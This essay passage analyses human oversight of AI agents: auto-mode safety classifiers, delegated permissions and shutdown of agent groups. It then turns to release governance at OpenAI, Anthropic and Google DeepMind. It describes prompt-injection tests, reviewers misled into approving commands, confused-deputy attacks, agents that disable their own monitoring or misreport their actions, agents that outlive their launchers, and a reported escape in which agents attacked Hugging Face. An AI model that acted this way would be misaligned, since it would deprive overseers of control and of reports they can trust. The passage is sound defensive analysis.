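In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but arguably worse for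 people who carefully review every action.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

In the experiment with hired testers, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did. Anthropic also compared flagged sessions from ordinary use and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode, against 6.3 per cent under manual approval.

The sessions were from May and June 2026, and all came from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. The grading model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10. The two percentages count sessions that scored 7 or above, but the gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

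This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic was studying its own product, and users had chosen their own settings. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose that 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions each included ten with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though auto mode had not reduced serious harm. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for instance, blocked attempts also triggered flags.

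Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. If the grader shares the classifier's blind spots, it will tend to miss the harm that the classifier let through.

Two outside companies have tested auto mode, though neither test was fully independent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7 per cent isn't an estimate for everyday use.

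Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9 per cent of attempts, so the test is little help in judging what auto mode itself adds.

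In OpenAI's own tests, its reviewer for Codex refused about 90 per cent of artificial cases of overstepping. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

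### Is this still human oversight?

On one view, people keep control under auto mode but exercise it at a different point. They decide which services the agent may send data to and which actions it may never take, and Baum and Laux count setting such limits as a form of control. They also approve the agent's plans, answer the questions that reach them and audit the results. Auto mode also does better on the counterfactual test if the alternative is a tired user who approves nearly everything, because such a user is more likely to let a dangerous command take effect.

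People can also reserve manual review for the riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for routine tasks but checks each action himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic published the article to promote auto mode and chose the customers in it, so it doesn't show how common this habit is. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

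The opposing view is that one model now judges another while people lose the ability to check either. The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may share weaknesses. Users can write rules, but the classifier interprets what those rules cover, and most of the misses Anthropic examined came from that kind of interpretation.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that using them takes skill, which working with agents erodes. The few questions that reach a user may also be harder than average, because the software has already dealt with the easy ones, and someone who hasn't examined a command for six months is badly placed to answer them.

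A classifier is a safeguard, not a human overseer, so people still oversee the agents only if somebody has the job of checking it. In the benefits office, that person would examine a sample of the actions the classifier had allowed, plant some known bad ones, and change the rules when it missed them. If nobody did this, the office might still have fewer accidents than with tired caseworkers clicking "approve", but people would no longer oversee individual actions or the system that checks them.

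The person with that job also needs to stay in practice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people. They also suggest giving reviewers records of finished tasks and asking them to work out what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation could then measure the reviewers' accuracy and speed.

### Authority that narrows as agents pass it on

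Agents can also start other agents and give them work. This can create what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an agent that is only allowed to read payslips could ask the payment agent to suspend a claim. If the payment agent treats the request as legitimate, the first agent gets around its restriction. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this mistake because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

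One remedy is to let permissions narrow, but never widen, each time one agent passes work to another. If H is the set of actions open to the head of the office, C the set open to the coordinating agent and S the set open to an agent it starts, then

H ⊇ C ⊇ S.

Each set contains the next. The head may suspend any payment, the coordinating agent only payments in suspected overpayment cases, and the payslip agent none at all. The payment system should also check that the agent making a request is acting for someone entitled to the result. Otherwise, the payslip agent could get a payment suspended by asking an agent with broader permissions to do it.

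Reid and colleagues would repeat this check at every consequential action, since the head might withdraw a permission halfway through a task.

Narrowing each agent's permissions does not limit what many agents do together. If the coordinating agent starts 50 agents and lets each suspend one payment, every agent stays within its permissions, but 50 people lose their payments. According to Surapani and colleagues, limiting such combined effects is one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

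### Approvals relayed by another agent

Suppose the payslip agent tells the coordinating agent that the manager has approved suspending a claim. The manager may have done so, or the payslip agent may have misread an email.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, offers a way to handle such a message. Under it, Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) and treat instructions from other sources as information. When one Claude agent directs others, it acts as a business or user towards them, but whatever they send back counts only as information. By that rule, the coordinating agent should treat the message as a report that the manager gave approval, and check it against the office's own record before acting.

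Under the constitution, Claude should also be more wary of messages that loosen restrictions than of those that tighten them. Claude can follow a request to be more careful even if it can't verify that the request came from the business. In the benefits office, "the manager says wait" would need less proof than "the manager says go ahead".

This rule gives less protection when one agent passes instructions to another. An agent treats work from a coordinating agent much like a request from a user, so a task that the coordinating agent made up would look fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is handed over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the results come back, because something the second agent read may have hijacked it.

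OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, resolves conflicts between instructions through a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each has a level of authority. The sensible way to apply this to a relayed approval is to give the message no extra authority just because it mentions someone who has it, because otherwise any agent could raise the authority of its own requests by adding a manager's name.

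Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of Anthropic's constitution, acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to it.

An agent can read too much into even a genuine instruction. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on her own computer. An agent could weaken its own supervision in the same way. If the head of the benefits office told an agent to clear up whatever was slowing down the night's work, the agent might take this as permission to switch off the software that monitors it.

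The head of the office really did give that instruction, so confirming its source wouldn't help. The agent wrongly assumed that the instruction covered the monitoring. Auto mode's classifier most often failed in the same way. Protection for monitoring therefore shouldn't depend on how a model interprets an instruction. The benefits office could give its agents logins that can't change monitoring settings, and require a named person to make any such change directly. To find out what happened, the office should consult logs that the agents can't edit, because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

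### Plans, drafts and spending limits

Approving a plan lets a person make one decision about many actions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they seem more willing to disagree with a plan. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing the risk of each plan instead of assessing the agent once, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do.

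However, an agent may depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. Approval is more useful if software compares the agent's actions with the plan and requires new approval when they differ. For example, the head of the office might approve a plan to compare payslips and list doubtful claims. If the agent then tries to suspend a payment, the software should stop the task, even if suspension seems like the obvious next step.

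People can also review finished work before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. In the benefits office, agents could prepare 14 suspensions overnight and leave them as drafts. At eight minutes each, a caseworker could check them all in just under two hours in the morning. She might also notice that nine of the 14 people have two jobs, a pattern she could easily miss if the requests arrived one at a time.

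The office can give agents more freedom where it can undo their actions. Agents could sort documents or draft letters without asking, but would need approval to post the letters. Some actions can be undone only for a while. If the office restores a suspended payment the same afternoon, the claimant probably suffers little harm, but restoring it three weeks later won't undo the damage if she has already lost her home. A one-day delay before each suspension takes effect would give a caseworker or the claimant time to object.

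Limiting how much money an agent can move, or how many actions it can take, contains the damage when nobody is watching. Suppose a faulty agent suspends one payment a minute from six in the evening until the first caseworker arrives at eight the next morning. It will have suspended 840 payments. With a limit of ten a night, it would have suspended only ten, whatever the fault. The limit has to apply to all the agents together, or 50 agents could suspend 500 payments. It can't replace review, because it doesn't ensure that the ten suspensions are correct.

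### Stopping a group of agents

Switching off the coordinating agent may not stop the agents it started. Reid and colleagues describe agents that keep running, unseen, after the one that launched them has ended. They recommend that shutting down an agent automatically shut down every agent it started, directly or indirectly. As a backup, each agent should stop by itself after a set time, and the system should limit how many can run at once. Reviewers also need less drastic powers, such as pausing one task, withdrawing access to a tool, undoing actions that haven't yet taken effect or returning the work to people.

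Anthropic wants Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause or stop, and to express any disagreement without resisting. A good shutdown should also work on an agent that doesn't comply. If the payment system can cancel the agents' logins, it can stop them from issuing suspensions even if they keep running.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. The agent might have closed a claimant's old claim but not yet opened the new one, leaving her with no payment. The office could reduce this risk by having the software apply linked changes together or not at all.

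The office should rehearse a shutdown using invented claims. Staff could start several agents, stop the coordinating agent, and count how many others are still working a minute later. They should also check for half-finished claims and find out how many of the next day's real claims caseworkers could decide by hand.

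## Who can stop the release of an AI model?

The benefits office can switch off its agents, but it had no say in whether the developer released the model they run on. The developer's executives usually make that decision after an internal review. Like caseworkers, the reviewers need power, information, self-control and fitting intentions. But they judge a few releases a year instead of 200 claims a day, and one mistake can affect everyone who uses the model.

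### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The Google DeepMind column describes the 2025 versions of the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Staff who write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough |
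| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board of directors | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports, and learn of other decisions afterwards | Not specified |
| Evidence | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards; outside opinions if the group wants them | The risk report, internal criticism and any outside feedback | The safety case and test results |

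OpenAI's leaders appoint the group that advises them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, they choose its members for one-year terms and name its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, refers to the same release procedure. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes.

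The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a veto in one situation to the company's board and its trust, a body of outsiders who can choose most of the directors. Both must approve the risk report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, meaning that the company argues that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

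The policy doesn't specify who judges whether that argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they decide when the veto meant to restrain them applies. The policy handles a similar question better by letting any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much. For the most capable models, that declaration triggers an outside review.

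### Can the reviewers say no?

An adviser's objection stops a release only if the company's leaders accept it. Suppose an advisory group would object to 80 per cent of unsafe releases, and the leaders would accept three-quarters of those objections. The company would then stop 60 per cent of unsafe releases. Giving the group a veto would raise that to 80 per cent, but would also block every safe release it mistakenly opposed. These figures are invented, and no company publishes real ones.

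OpenAI's board has more power than the advisory group. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes these safety decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit parent kept total control.

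But the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require the committee to approve each release. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions. In Baum and Laux's terms, the committee has a switch rather than a gate, so it must learn of a problem in time to act. OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own servers after release, but nobody can recall a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded.

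A right to approve releases also gives little control if a team can launch without asking. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review their most powerful models before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported a claim by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that its Bing search engine had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

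OpenAI's directors may have known less than its staff. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that an employee stopped a director in a hallway to ask about the India test, which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned in a long board meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found approval for only one of them. Much of this account comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, but Microsoft has admitted the main point about India.

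A technical lock would have made the joint board harder to bypass. For example, Microsoft's servers could have blocked all output to customers from an unreleased model until the board recorded its approval of that exact version.

OpenAI has since announced some delays of its own. In August 2026, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Axios, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI later concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

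The delay shows that safety findings can hold up a valuable product, but not that the advisory group can force a delay, because the leaders may have wanted this one themselves. A case in which reviewers objected to a release the leaders wanted would be more revealing. There seems to be no public record of reviewers at any of the three companies blocking such a release. In November 2025, the Associated Press asked Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whether the committee had ever halted a release. He declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

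A company could test its reviewers before a real dispute arises by giving them a report with a planted flaw, such as results from a weaker version of the model, and seeing whether they notice and whether the release stops. OpenAI's 2025 framework shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts don't test the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

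Even a firm veto over releases would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing the model behind its agents when they escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform. Not For Private Gain lists decisions that employees made along the way, such as whether to supervise the model and how soon to resume training. A body meant to control such risks also needs authority over testing and internal use.

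### Where reviewers get their information

OpenAI's advisory group relies mainly on reports by the company's own staff, and it may ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong the internal work is. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

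*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what outsiders can find with little help from the company. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one.

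Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They challenged the claim about stealth by citing two accidents in which ordinary checks failed even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

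Google DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The accidents count against that premise, even if they reveal little about deliberate sabotage. A scheming model might also disguise sabotage as a routine update.

The reviewers praised the company for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but they had to supply their own definition of "severe harm". They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. Their review appeared in April 2026, long after the model's release, so it could not affect that decision, though it could improve later safety cases.

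Anthropic has firmer rules for outside reviewers. They may have no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve them, and they receive a nearly complete risk report. But the company sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, and by then the chief executive and the officer have normally approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report.

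OpenAI began bringing outsiders into the company in November 2026, under agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

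*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

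The last right is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing. Still, Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers say much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also have no vote on releases, so they can only inform the people who decide.

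### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend partly on employees who are willing to talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, matters for release decisions. The firings became public on 1 October 2026. A week later, the three published a letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

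Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers reject that account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also fear that the company's statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

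Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has good reason to protect confidential information, since details of an unreleased model or its safeguards could help an attacker. An employee can break a sensible rule while trying to improve safety. But OpenAI has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge. Even if the dismissals were justified, other staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little.

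As one remedy, a board committee could review the dismissal of anyone whose job includes informing outside evaluators. The committee could see confidential evidence that the company can't publish. Anthropic's policy has a related safeguard. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### The US government's part in releases

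Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced when American companies release models. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require developers to get a license. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

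OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 between those dates, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and limited the launch at the government's request. The company expected to make the models generally available in the following weeks.

In October, an analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare* called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. The argument is that a voluntary request can work much like an order when the government making it also has the power to compel. A developer shows the government a model before release, and the government may ask it to wait or to restrict access. The developer is free to refuse, but it has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. When OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, Anthropic's models had been unavailable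 for two weeks.

This differs from ordinary licensing because no law requires a developer to apply for permission. One forced withdrawal also doesn't show that the government would punish every refusal, and OpenAI may have thought a limited launch was sensible. But an informal system can restrict a release without published criteria, a named official who decides or a way to appeal, all of which a formal licensing system would normally have.

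This makes it harder to tell who decided. Commerce clearly forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. OpenAI formally made the decision about GPT-5.6, but the government's request may have determined what it decided. OpenAI disclosed the request in the system card, which is more than many companies would do, but an outsider would also need to know which officials made it, what evidence they had and what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

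If a model later causes harm, the problem of many hands could make it difficult to hold either the company or the state responsible. Executives could point out that officials had examined the model, and officials could reply that the framework was voluntary and the company chose to release it. A short public record of each request, the official responsible and the company's response would make both excuses harder to use, even if the technical evidence stayed secret.

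### The case for leaving the decision to executives

One serious argument for giving executives the final say is that somebody should be clearly responsible. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate accepts whatever risk remains, so there is a particular person to hold to account. If five committees each had a veto, it could be harder to say who was responsible for a harmful release, or for withholding a model that would have helped people.

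Executives can also consider matters outside an advisory group's remit. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and delaying it may leave hospitals exposed for longer. A group that could block a decision by failing to reach one might also delay an urgent fix, which OpenAI's rule against filibusters seems meant to prevent. As for giving outsiders more power, Anthropic notes that there are not yet well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports.

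Competition is a weaker argument for executive control. A company may reason that holding back its model achieves little if a rival will soon release a similar one. This is sometimes true, but it is also the argument executives under commercial pressure have the strongest incentive to believe. Anthropic's policy accounts for this incentive by requiring the board and the trust to approve a report when this reasoning plays a major role.

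A deadline could address the worry about filibusters. The advisory group might have ten days to object, after which silence would count as consent. If it objected, the executive could still go ahead, but only with the approval of a board committee, and the company would publicly disclose that it had overruled its advisers.

A board can already replace a chief executive who ignores warnings, as defenders of executive control could point out, but it may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Directors are more likely to be able to use a power to delay one model for a few weeks, although that power is much smaller.
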